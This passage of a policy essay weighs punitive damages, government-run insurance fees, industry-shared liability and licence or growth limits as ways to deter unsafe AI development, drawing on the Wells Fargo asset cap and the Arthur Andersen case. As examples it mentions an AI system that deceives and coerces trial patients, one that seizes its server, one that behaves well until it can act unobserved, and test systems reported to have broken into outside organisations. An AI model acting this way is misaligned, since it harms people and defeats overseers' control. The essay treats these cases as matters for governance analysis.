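In an earlier model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each of several teams has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses its own level of safety between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The parameter e measures each team's enmity towards the others. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

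When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ / (e × n), as long as μ is below e × n. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. At the same μ, halving the enmity (e) between two teams removes the risk. The model includes no deposit or fine, but its results suggest that a merger or a joint project could achieve some of the same reduction in risk.

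Fear of disaster cancels out in Tan's model but matters here, because a team that is behind can win only by cutting its safety below the leader's, which would replace a safer system with a more dangerous one. If everyone's capabilities are known, the leading team can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, and the second team decides that overtaking is not worth the extra danger. With e at 1, a leader 0.5 ahead can take half of all possible precautions, while one barely ahead can take almost none. This supports the idea that the race between near-equals is the dangerous one, and that a developer with a comfortable lead can wait for a certificate.

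Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with μ and e at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when teams learn their own capabilities, and is also 67% when they learn each other's. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from success, but to set off a sprint near the end, when the trailing side sees that its rival is about to deploy. Abraham and colleagues, however, want more verification, because countries cannot sustain restraint if they cannot detect acceleration.

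These findings concern different kinds of information. A developer can hold back more safely when it knows that a rival has kept its promise, but may feel that holding back is reckless if it knows the rival is a month from finishing. Inspectors in a deposit scheme must be able to establish whether a developer has deployed without a certificate. They do not need to tell competitors how close the developer is to its next system, and on this evidence they should not.

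## Proposals to charge developers before a catastrophe

Under Tan's proposal, a developer that follows the rules gets its deposit back. Other proposals would charge developers for the risk itself. Because nobody can collect after an unrecoverable catastrophe, these proposals would charge the developer after a smaller accident or before training begins, or collect the money from rival companies.

### Paying for the disaster that did not happen

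In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making a developer pay, after a near miss, for the catastrophe it risked. It would pay through punitive damages, which a court awards to a victim on top of compensation. In his example, an AI system recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. When honest recruitment fails, the system deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average damage of $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, which is split among the 100 participants, so each receives another $20 million.

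Weil gives the general rule in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*. One plaintiff's punitive damages are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

where

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate;
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages;
- CT is the total compensable harm from the system;
- EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury;
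- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

The elasticity measures how much precautions against the small harm also reduce the risk of the large one. If measures that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. A developer that fears lawsuits will try to prevent the accidents that lead to them, which reduces the risk of catastrophe only if the same measures work against both.

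Suppose the drug-trial system also injures 100 patients through ordinary dosing errors, also causing $10 million in harm. If the elasticity is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the dosing errors, the average is 0.6. The deceived patients share $1.67 billion, and the patients injured by dosing errors share $333 million. The total is still $2 billion because the elasticities affect only how the plaintiffs divide it. A developer that makes its system less likely to cause a catastrophe saves money only if the jury notices and lowers N.

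The $2 billion award covers the whole risk only if the near miss was certain to happen. A developer that saw a 10% chance of such an accident would expect to pay $200 million for $2 billion of expected harm, so the award would have to be $20 billion to charge it in full. The formula gives $20 billion if CT is the compensable harm the developer should have expected beforehand, which is $1 million in this example. But Weil also says that juries can estimate CT from the harm the system actually did, which would make the award $2 billion again.

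The asset ceiling also limits his proposal. If a life is valued at $1 million, the award for a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction is $8 billion, which a developer worth $850 billion can pay. Once the risk exceeds about one in 9,400, the award is more than the developer owns. In the AXRP interview, Weil concedes that the award would be too big if the chance of catastrophe were 50%, and contrasts this with odds of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. If the catastrophe were extinction, the developer could pay in full only at the last of these odds.

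An award that nobody could pay in full may still deter a developer. In the example with a $5 billion gain and a 0.1% added risk, the formula gives an award of $8 trillion. The developer can lose only $850 billion, but if it sees a 10% chance of a near miss and a judgment, its expected sanction is $85 billion, 17 times the gain.

When the risk is small, whether a charge deters a developer can depend on the value placed on each life. Weil describes a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, and calls this a bad bet for the world. The developer's expected gain is $50 billion. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $80 billion and a charge for the full amount stops the developer, but at $1 million a life the charge is $8 billion and the developer goes ahead.

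### What American courts would allow

US courts would probably cut such an award long before the developer ran out of money. They currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases. They also limit the amount. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages where compensation was $1 million. It said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would satisfy due process, the constitutional protection against arbitrary punishment, and that the limit could be lower where compensation was substantial.

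The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the $2 billion falls to $90 million, and a developer that sees a 10% chance of a near miss faces an expected sanction of $9 million. Deterring the $5 billion shortcut requires an expected sanction of $4.15 billion. At 9 to 1 and the same odds, the sanction would reach that level only if the victims suffered about $4.6 billion of harm, which is too much to count as a near miss.

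The Court also tells judges to compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm* the relevant fine was $10,000. Under that test, California's $1 million cap would weigh against a $2 billion award, so a low cap on fines might also limit private damages.

Utah's highest court had defended the $145 million award partly with Becker's logic, citing testimony that the insurer would be punished in at most one in 50,000 cases. The Supreme Court held that the Utah court's reasons had no bearing on whether the award was reasonable or proportionate to the harm.

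*Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) is an even bigger obstacle. The Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. The jury can count potential harm, but only to the plaintiff, as the legal site JD Supra explains. Nearly all of Weil's N is potential harm to other people. Even at $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to only $10 of potential harm to one plaintiff.

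The most favorable precedent is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which a company that had acted in bad faith owed $19,000 in actual damages and $10 million in punitive damages, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. The Supreme Court upheld the award after considering both the actual and the potential harm, according to the legal database Casemine. But it decided the other two cases later.

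Weil knows this and doesn't expect judges to adopt his scheme on their own. He argues that it fits the main reason for punitive damages, which is that compensation alone deters too little. He also argues that a legislature could drop the malice requirement. A statute would also warn developers in advance, which might satisfy the Court's concern about fair notice. It is less clear how a statute would avoid the rule in *Philip Morris*.

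He would also make developers strictly liable for AI accidents. Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if the cost of insuring themselves against injury rises by more than the added safety is worth to them.

To help a jury estimate N, Weil suggests that specialists test whether a system could cause each kind of catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so, then add up the expected harms. The sum would be a minimum because the tests would miss some dangers. Jurors would have to judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it before the accident while still learning from how the system failed, which is difficult. Weil responds that every safety policy relies on some estimate of the risk, and that a regulator writing rules in advance knows less than a jury that has seen a failure.

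### Hidden accidents and missing warnings

Punitive damages give a developer a reason to avoid near misses, but it could avoid them without making its systems any less dangerous. Suppose a developer faces a 50% chance of a near miss that would lead to a $2 billion award. For the same cost, it can either patch the visible faults, which cuts the chance of a near miss to 5% but doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe, or do research that halves the risk of catastrophe but doesn't change the chance of a near miss. The patch reduces its expected damages by $900 million and the research doesn't reduce them at all, so it chooses the patch.

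Weil acknowledges this problem and replies that punitive damages should apply only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large one. Dividing the award by the chance of a near miss would help more. The award would then be $4 billion if that chance were 50% and $40 billion if it were 5%. The patch would therefore leave the expected payment unchanged, while the research would save $1 billion. This stops working once the chance of a near miss falls below about one in 425, because the award would then exceed the developer's $850 billion. The jury would also have to estimate another probability.

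Some catastrophes may come without a near miss. Filan suggested to Weil that a very capable system might behave well until it could do something terrible and get away with it. Weil answered that developers only have to expect a near miss to be deterred, and that some dangerous systems would reveal themselves because they had narrow or short-term goals, or tried to seize power and failed. He admitted that he didn't know how common such warnings would be, and said that other policies are needed where developers can be confident that none will come.

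*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) describes further weaknesses of liability. Developers may move to countries with weaker rules, and governments that build or use AI respond to politics more than to lawsuits. A company that speeds up the AI race by publishing research that helps its rivals catch up isn't liable, because the link to any later accident is too remote. Liability also doesn't fund safety research that benefits everyone.

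### A fee for each training run

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers whether or not a near miss ever occurs. Trout thinks that harms correlated with catastrophe may be hard to find, that courts would estimate the correlations erratically, and that developers might gain more by spending on lawyers than on safety. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to buy insurance from the government and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would equal the expected harm from disasters too large for private insurers to cover.

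A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and a survey would supply the probabilities. Trout proposes surveying independent experts, officials and the developers, perhaps once a year, and then fixing the scale of fees until the next survey. To discourage careless or dishonest answers, he would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimates and predict what the others will answer, and they earn a bonus if their own answer is more common than people predicted. Someone who sincerely holds a view tends to expect others to underestimate how many people share it, so an honest answer has the best chance of a bonus, provided that most of the others are honest too.

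Developers have a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. The developer would then have no direct reason to lie, and its frank answers could raise its competitors' fees. Trout would also fine collusion heavily and ensure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers.

Honest experts may disagree about the risk, and Trout doesn't specify how to combine their estimates. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5%, while a tenth of the respondents put it at 25% or more. Estimates for a single training run could differ much more. If half of the experts say that a run carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction and half say 1 in 100,000, the fee depends heavily on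 the method used to combine their answers. The table values a life at $1 million.

| Method | Risk used | Fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the lower estimate | 1 in 100,000 | $80 billion |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 10,000 | $800 billion |
| Ordinary average | about 1 in 2,000 | $4 trillion |
| Accept the higher estimate | 1 in 1,000 | $8 trillion |

Using the median expert estimate is no safer. If 51 out of 100 experts give the lower estimate, the fee is $80 billion, but if two of them switch to the higher one, it rises to $8 trillion.

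A developer can risk punitive damages that exceed the asset ceiling, but it can't lawfully start a training run until it has paid the fee. A fee above the ceiling would therefore block the run, and at $8 trillion the programme would in effect be a ban. A developer could still train the model without paying. If it had an even chance of being caught evading an $80 billion fee, the penalty would have to exceed $160 billion to deter it. A regulator would do better to monitor the data centres and stop the run, because a training run of this size is hard to hide.

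Trout wants the fee to depend on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Computing power is easy to measure, but two developers using the same amount would pay the same fee even if one were far more careful. He criticizes American nuclear fees, which depended on a reactor's maximum output, for the same fault. His remedy is partly indirect, since safety research should lower the experts' estimates and therefore the next year's fees. To fund the research, the government would add money to projects that developers support, and much more to those with many backers. If four developers gave $25 million each, the standard formula would raise the total to $400 million, while a single gift of $100 million would attract no government money.

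For disasters that people survive, the government would be selling real insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a similar backstop above private insurance, and argues that committing to it in advance lets the government demand security measures or premiums in return. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can keep profits private while the public bears the losses. A fee that matched the risk would largely meet that objection. After an unrecoverable catastrophe, the government couldn't pay either, and Trout accepts that for those risks his premium is really a tax.

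### Sending the bill to rivals

Friedman proposes that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other leading developers should pay the rest. He models this on the funds American insurers use to cover a failed competitor's customers. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which regulators might estimate from the computing power it used, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

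Suppose a developer worth $850 billion causes $2 trillion of damage. Its rivals would owe the remaining $1.15 trillion, and one with a 30% share would owe $345 billion. A shortcut that adds a 0.1% chance of this accident would add $345 million to that rival's expected loss, so the rival has good reason to find out what the developer is doing. Friedman expects such companies to agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools for controlling AI systems, and form a mutual insurer that charges riskier members more. Large American law firms already insure each other in this way. He suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law, because competitors who set rules together can attract antitrust lawsuits.

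The rivals may be unable to stop a shortcut that would gain the developer $5 billion. Together they expect to lose $1.15 billion from it, and the developer expects to lose $850 million. Even if they offered the developer the full $1.15 billion to give up the shortcut, that payment and its own avoided loss would total only $2 billion. The threat of expulsion from a mutual insurer would be stronger if the law required membership. Each rival may also leave the monitoring to the others, because it would pay for the inspections it carried out but receive only part of the benefit.

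A developer that expects its rivals to cover the excess might also take less care. Friedman would therefore make the rivals pay only after the responsible company had exhausted its own funds. That company would lose as much as it would without his scheme, but the excess would fall on the industry, which is better placed to object than the victims are. He accepts that regulators might want to keep a company in business if its safety research was valuable, in which case the rivals' money could be a loan.

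The scheme raises the asset ceiling from the value of one company to the value of the industry, which is a large improvement for many disasters but not all. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, more than ten companies worth $1.5 trillion each could pay. An unrecoverable catastrophe would also destroy the rivals along with the developer. Each would lose everything regardless of liability law, so owing a share of the damages would give it no further reason to avoid that outcome. As with Weil's damages, the scheme reduces the worst risks only if the precautions that companies demand against survivable disasters also work against unrecoverable ones.

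### The $20 billion test

Trout (2025) examined whether AI developers lack the money to pay for disasters that insurers would cover. He estimated that one company could get at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance across several policies, then assessed which developers could absorb a liability of that size. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because investors might have provided the money or might have left.

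That was in mid-2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. By mid-2026 its cash and short-term investments alone were more than six times the $20 billion. This strengthens Trout's earlier conclusion that a shortage of assets is not the main reason developers take too little care, a conclusion that surprised him and went against his previous papers. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but a 0.1% chance of losing $20 billion is an expected loss of just $20 million.

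The test also provides little evidence about an unrecoverable catastrophe, for which every developer is judgment-proof. Trout chose the figure to find out what private insurance could correct, and he concludes that insurers would do more good by restraining the race among developers than by adding money. Competition leads developers to do some safety work, because customers reward them for fixing everyday faults such as invented facts, but not for reducing a remote risk of disaster. Trout cites press reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

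Insurance also gives a developer less reason to be careful, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, prices and refusals to insure outweigh that effect. Ordinary policies do little to reduce catastrophic harm, because they usually exclude warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, and limit what they pay for any one claim. Trout proposes compulsory catastrophe cover to fill that gap, and would not let developers buy it from insurers they wholly own. He hopes that precautions against insurable catastrophes would also reduce the risk of extinction. He doesn't think insurance can replace regulation, but in 2024 he described it as a way to gather information about risks and develop safer designs, which would make good rules easier to write.

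### The near misses of 2026

In summer 2026, systems under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into Hugging Face and three other organisations. These breaches show how the proposals would work in practice. Under existing law, the victims could sue for their losses. Weil notes that American product liability doesn't cover a system that a company runs only for its own purposes, so the victims would probably have to prove negligence. That might be easier than usual because they could point to a specific precaution, isolating the test environment properly. Punitive damages would still require malice or recklessness.

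Weil's scheme would suit these cases quite well. One of his examples of a near miss is a system that takes over its server and harms some people before anyone shuts it down. Better isolation would also make it harder for a more dangerous model to escape, so the elasticity should be fairly high. The developers could reply that their systems had narrow goals and would never have gone further. Weil accepts that a developer may not have risked much if it can show that it was confident of this beforehand, but he doubts that many could show this.

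If the breach of Hugging Face cost $5 million and a jury put the risk of extinction at one in a million, the formula would add $8 billion, valuing each life at $1 million. The 9-to-1 ratio would cut that to $45 million. A legislature would also have to specify that the scheme covered tests, since Weil ties the charge to the decision to train or deploy a system. The scheme also depends on someone suing, and a victim that does business with the developer may prefer a quiet settlement.

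Trout's fee would have been due before the models existed, so the breaches would have triggered no new payment. If the breaches had led the experts to raise their estimate at the next survey from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000, the fee for a training run of the same size would have doubled from $80 billion to $160 billion for every developer, not only the two whose systems had escaped.

Under Friedman's proposal, rival developers would almost certainly have owed nothing, because OpenAI and Anthropic could pay for breaches like these themselves. The rivals would still have learned from the incidents whose future accidents they might have to cover. A mutual insurer could have raised the two companies' contributions and refused to renew their cover until its engineers had inspected the test environments. If the law barred uninsured developers from operating, that refusal would halt their work within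 weeks, while a lawsuit over the same breach could take years.

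## Wells Fargo's asset cap and the loss of an AI licence

Regulators can punish a company by halting its work or growth instead of fining it. The company loses money it hoped to make, and nobody has to collect a payment. In the longest test of this approach, the US Federal Reserve, which supervises large banks, stopped Wells Fargo from growing for more than seven years.

### Seven years at $1.95 trillion

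In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. After more scandals, the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) capped the bank's assets, averaged over two quarters, at their end-of-2017 level of about $1.95 trillion. To have the limit lifted, the bank had to write plans for better board oversight and risk management, get the Fed to accept them, carry them out and complete an outside review. The order had no end date, and the Fed could add restrictions if progress was too slow. The Fed's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) said that the bank could still take deposits and make loans, and that the bank would replace four directors.

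Hardly anyone expected the cap to hurt much. The bank estimated that it would cut 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million (Oman Observer, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal*, 2018). Executives thought they could finish the work in a year or so, and in the following months more analysts upgraded the bank than downgraded it (Levitt, *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, 2025).

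InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) put the forgone profit at about $4 billion by August 2020, assuming the bank would otherwise have grown as fast as its competitors and earned as much on its assets. Levitt's comparison with major peers gave about $36 billion by February 2025. Bloomberg's *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025) gave about $39 billion by the time the cap ended. These estimates are rough, because a bank with so many problems might have grown slowly anyway. But other large US banks' assets grew by between 18.5% and 141.8% over the period, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, while Wells Fargo's barely changed.

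The bank also paid large fines and settlements during those years. The table draws on a Wells Fargo notice (2018), Reuters' *Wells Fargo's long road to lifting $1.95 trillion asset cap* (2025), and material from two campaign groups, the National Legal and Policy Center (2026) and Americans for Financial Reform (2023).

| Date | Amount | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2018 | $1 billion | Mistreatment of consumers |
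| February 2020 | $3 billion | Fraudulent sales practices |
| September 2021 | $250 million | Failure to meet a 2018 order |
| December 2022 | $3.7 billion | Car loans, mortgages and bank accounts |
| March 2023 | $97.8 million | Poor oversight of compliance with sanctions |

These come to about $8 billion, some of which went to customers. The forgone profit was nearly five times as much. Bankers told InvestmentNews that the cap was the harshest measure regulators had, short of closing a bank, partly because it kept reducing earnings every quarter. Fear of a cap spread to other banks. In October 2024 an analyst asked the head of Citigroup whether her bank was under a secret asset cap. Levitt reports that she gave a vague answer, and that Citigroup's shares had fallen 5% by the time she denied it.

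### What the cap changed

Tim Sloan, the chief executive when the cap began, left in 2019. By 2021, ten of the 17 members of the operating committee were new to the company, according to Wells Fargo. Levitt reports that Sloan's successor, Charlie Scharf, hired thousands of people to oversee risks, and that executives had to defend each repair before a panel that scored it from 1 to 100. The problems included a branch where a manager looking into a customer's complaint had found a heap of unopened deposit bags in a closet.

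This took far longer than the Fed had intended. When the bank was fined in 2021, after more than three years under the cap, it had still not satisfied another regulator's order. One reason for the delay was that the target was vague. The bank and the Fed spent months agreeing on what it meant to "adopt and implement" the changes. Levitt contrasts this with 2016, when the bank twice failed a review of its plan for being wound down in a crisis. The Fed banned it from certain acquisitions and from setting up international units, and the bank produced an acceptable plan within months. In *Wells shed its asset cap — but it isn't clear why*, Campbell quotes Karen Petrou, a financial consultant, who argued that supervisors should have increased the penalty if the bank kept failing to comply.

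The Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025 and ended the rest of the order in March 2026. The vote to lift the cap was unanimous, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo can finally grow again, clears asset cap hurdle*. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, credited management, the board and strict supervision. American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* notes that most of the bank's regulatory orders from the 2010s ended after President Trump returned to office, so politics may have affected the timing. The outside reviews and the internal changes suggest that most of the improvement was real. It is harder to tell whether the cap caused it, since the bank was also paying fines, changing its leaders and answering to several other regulators.

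### A limit on computing power

A regulator could write a similar order for an AI developer. The order would cap the computing power the developer could use for training each quarter at its level before the violation, until an outside reviewer confirmed that its test environments were secure. A milder version would bar new releases but leave existing products on sale. If the law required developers to hold a licence, a harsher version would suspend or revoke it, and the developer could no longer train or sell advanced models while it was without one.

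The compute limit would probably constrain a developer sooner than the asset cap constrained Wells Fargo. More than five years into the cap, Scharf said it was "not a material limitation" at the time because demand for loans was weak, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*. A developer trying to build a larger model every year would be constrained immediately.

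But a firm can still take more risk under a limit on its size. *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo* reports that in 2018, while the bank's total assets shrank, its risk-weighted assets (a measure that counts risky loans for more than safe ones) rose from 64.6% to 65.8% of the total. A developer under a limit on computing power could look for more efficient algorithms, which might produce an equally dangerous model. It could also save computing power by running fewer safety tests, so the regulator would need to exempt those tests from the limit.

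### A delay longer than the lead

In the opening example, a developer worth $850 billion gains $5 billion from a shortcut. Suppose, as with the daily fine, that this gets its model to market 90 days early. If the regulator is certain to suspend sales for more than 90 days, the developer loses more time than it saved. If the chance of a suspension is 50%, the suspension must last more than 180 days. In general, it has to exceed the lead divided by the chance of being suspended. (The developer's fear of its own destruction would cut the 180 days to about 150, but rivalry or optimism may remove that fear.)

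To set a suspension, a regulator only needs to know how much time the shortcut saved, whereas to set a fine it needs to know the size of the gain. Engineers elsewhere can say roughly how long a skipped test takes.

The suspension also avoids the asset ceiling in the earlier case, where a $500 billion gain required a fine of about $998 billion, because the developer does not have to raise that sum in cash. If 90 days are worth $500 billion, a 180-day suspension costs the developer $1,000 billion. Half of that is the gain itself, which the developer never receives, and the other half comes out of a company worth $850 billion.

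Even the threat of permanent closure would not deter every developer. A start-up worth $2 billion that hopes to gain $5 billion can lose at most $7 billion, so it would take the risk unless it thought the chance of closure was above 71%. Closure is still a stronger deterrent than a fine due before the gain arrives, which could never deter this start-up.

The later days of a long suspension also add little deterrence. If the chance of a sanction is only 10%, the rule gives a suspension of 900 days, by which time the model would be obsolete and the developer would hardly care about being unable to sell it. The regulator would have to stop later models as well. A suspension also can't undo the benefit a developer has already gained from using the model. If the developer has spent two months using it to help build the next one, withdrawing it from sale leaves most of that advantage in place.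 It is therefore best to stop a model before its release or before its training, which is also when stopping it does most to prevent a catastrophe.

### Three proposals

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for AI developers in September 2023, two years before their bill with the million-dollar daily fine. Their one-page framework would have made developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, register with an independent oversight body that could audit companies seeking a licence. To hold a licence, developers would have had to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents. Withdrawing the licence is the obvious response if a developer breaks these conditions, but the framework didn't specify when the body could do so, for how long, or what would happen to models already in use.

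The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* is much more precise, though it would not have created a licence that could be revoked. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced it on 19 December 2024, and it expired when that Congress ended two weeks later. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to run the office's evaluation and submit the results before deploying a model. The office would then have had up to 90 days to review the model, and could have prohibited its deployment if the developer had done too little to prevent chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. A developer could have requested a second review of up to 90 more days or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce.

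A second review could therefore have cancelled all the time saved in the 90-day example, without anyone having to design a penalty. But a developer that ignored the procedure would have faced a fine of "not more than $1,000,000 per day", or at most $90 million over those 90 days, which is less than 2% of the gain. The ban had stronger backing, since the Attorney General could have gone to court to enforce it and anyone who knowingly broke it could have gone to prison for up to ten years. The text doesn't clearly require a developer to wait for the office's decision before deploying, although regulations could have added that.

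The bill also had two gaps that matter for an unrecoverable catastrophe. The office could not have required tests for risks outside its five categories, so a model that might escape human control would have passed unless the danger fell within one of them. The bill defined "deploy" as giving outsiders access, so a developer could have kept using a prohibited model internally. Owners would have had to report any data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second, which at full theoretical speed could complete 10^26 operations in less than twelve days. A regulator could use that register to find these data centres if it wanted to limit training too.

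The European Union already has such a power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Act's stated penalty for ignoring a request is the fine of up to 3% of turnover. If a model's European sales are worth more than that, the provider could in principle pay the fine and keep selling, although few large companies would want to defy a regulator so openly. A withdrawal would also remove only the provider's gains from Europe. By early December 2026 the Commission had not yet used Article 93 against OpenAI or Anthropic.

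### Whether a government would go through with it

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, shows how much more a licence can matter than a fine. It audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in late 2001. In March 2002 the US Justice Department announced obstruction of justice charges against Andersen because its staff had shredded Enron documents. Many clients left before the trial began. A jury convicted the firm in June, and because US securities rules do not let a convicted felon audit public companies, Andersen gave up that work in August. The court later fined it $500,000, which was about half an hour's revenue for a firm that took in about $9 billion a year. Andersen could have paid the fine, but it couldn't survive without its clients and the right to audit.

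In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions. By then almost nothing was left of the firm. A court can refund a wrongly imposed fine, and a regulator can end a suspension early, but neither can put a dissolved firm back together. AI regulators would have good reason to fear destroying a firm by mistake, because they would often have to act on disputed evidence about a danger that had not yet materialised.

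Prosecutors became more careful after Andersen. When KPMG, another large accounting firm, admitted in 2005 that it had helped rich clients evade tax, an indictment might have left only three firms to audit most of the world's biggest companies. The Justice Department settled for $456 million and an outside monitor. In 2012 the bank HSBC paid $1.9 billion over money laundering and also avoided a conviction. Attorney General Eric Holder told senators the following year that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges could damage the economy. He later said people had misunderstood him.

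The fear may have been exaggerated. In a 2013 study of American public companies convicted between 2001 and 2010, Gabriel Markoff found none that had failed because of the conviction. Prosecutors may have charged only companies that were likely to survive, so this doesn't prove that charging the others would have been safe. InvestmentNews notes that several banks have since pleaded guilty and found the consequences manageable. This was partly because regulators let them keep their licences, which makes revocation a less credible threat.

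The Fed relaxed even the Wells Fargo cap when the country needed the bank. In April 2020 the US government was paying banks to make emergency loans to small businesses, and Wells Fargo calculated that it could make only $10 billion of them before reaching its limit. The Fed agreed to "temporarily and narrowly modify" the restriction. A government that relied on an AI developer for its cyber defences would probably make similar exceptions, and the dependence has already begun. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

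If its licence were revoked, the developer would lose its $850 billion value as well as the gain, so a chance of revocation of about one in 200 would deter it from taking the $5 billion shortcut. For a $500 billion gain, the chance would have to be about 37%. Executives might believe the first figure, though perhaps not for a single skipped test. The second is much harder to believe, because a government would have to be willing to close a company on the verge of a $500 billion advance, perhaps one that it hoped would keep the country ahead of its rivals.

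A bar on new models is a more credible threat than a full shutdown because customers can keep using the old ones. The Fed could leave Wells Fargo's asset cap in place for seven years largely because the cap never stopped customers from using their accounts. An AI regulator with the power to freeze a developer at its present size could likewise carry out that threat without cutting off hospitals, software firms or ministries.

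### Staff, weights and rivals

When Andersen collapsed, many of its partners and employees took their clients to the remaining firms. Researchers from an AI developer that was shut down would also find new jobs quickly and take what they knew with them, perhaps to a less careful company or another country. They would lose any shares they held, which might make them press for caution while the company was still running, but the industry would keep most of its ability to build dangerous systems.

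The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would still exist after the company stopped trading. In a bankruptcy, creditors would want to sell them. Security staff might leave while the weights were still worth stealing. A law on revocation should therefore specify who takes custody of the weights, who pays to guard them and when somebody may delete them. The Senate bill would have required developers to protect their weights, but it made no provision for a developer that could no longer do so. A short suspension avoids most of these problems, since the developer keeps its staff and has a reason to guard weights it will soon be able to use again.

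Wells Fargo's competitors took the growth it missed under the asset cap, and an AI developer's rivals would likewise gain if its licence were suspended. If those rivals are under the same regulator, the prospect of losing its lead to a more careful company helps deter the developer. If the closest rival is abroad and takes greater risks, a long suspension can increase the danger by letting that rival get ahead. A regulator could limit the suspension to the time needed to fix the fault, but a suspension shorter than the lead gained by the shortcut divided by the probability of a sanction won't deter the developer from taking it. If a foreign rival is only weeks behind, any suspension will be either too short to deter the shortcut or long enough to increase the danger.

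Another objection to licences is that they protect the companies that already have them. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked senators in May 2023 for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models, many people suspected that he wanted to keep newcomers out. The concern is reasonable, since large companies can afford lawyers and long reviews more easily than start-ups can. The Senate bill said that new requirements should not bar new entrants, but its main protection for them was a computing threshold, which spares small developers only until they try to compete at the frontier.

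Protection from competition can make a licence a stronger deterrent, however. The economist Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that American banks had taken more risks as competition reduced the value of their charters, because they had less to lose. If he was right, a regulator that reduces the exclusivity critics dislike by granting licences freely will also weaken the threat of revocation. A growth limit like the Fed's largely avoids this trade-off. It needs no licence, so it creates no barrier for newcomers, and it applies only to a company that has already broken the rules.

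## Personal liability of bankers and AI executives

Fines, suspensions and growth limits all take money from a company's shareholders, but the executives who decide whether to skip a test may have quite different things to gain and lose.

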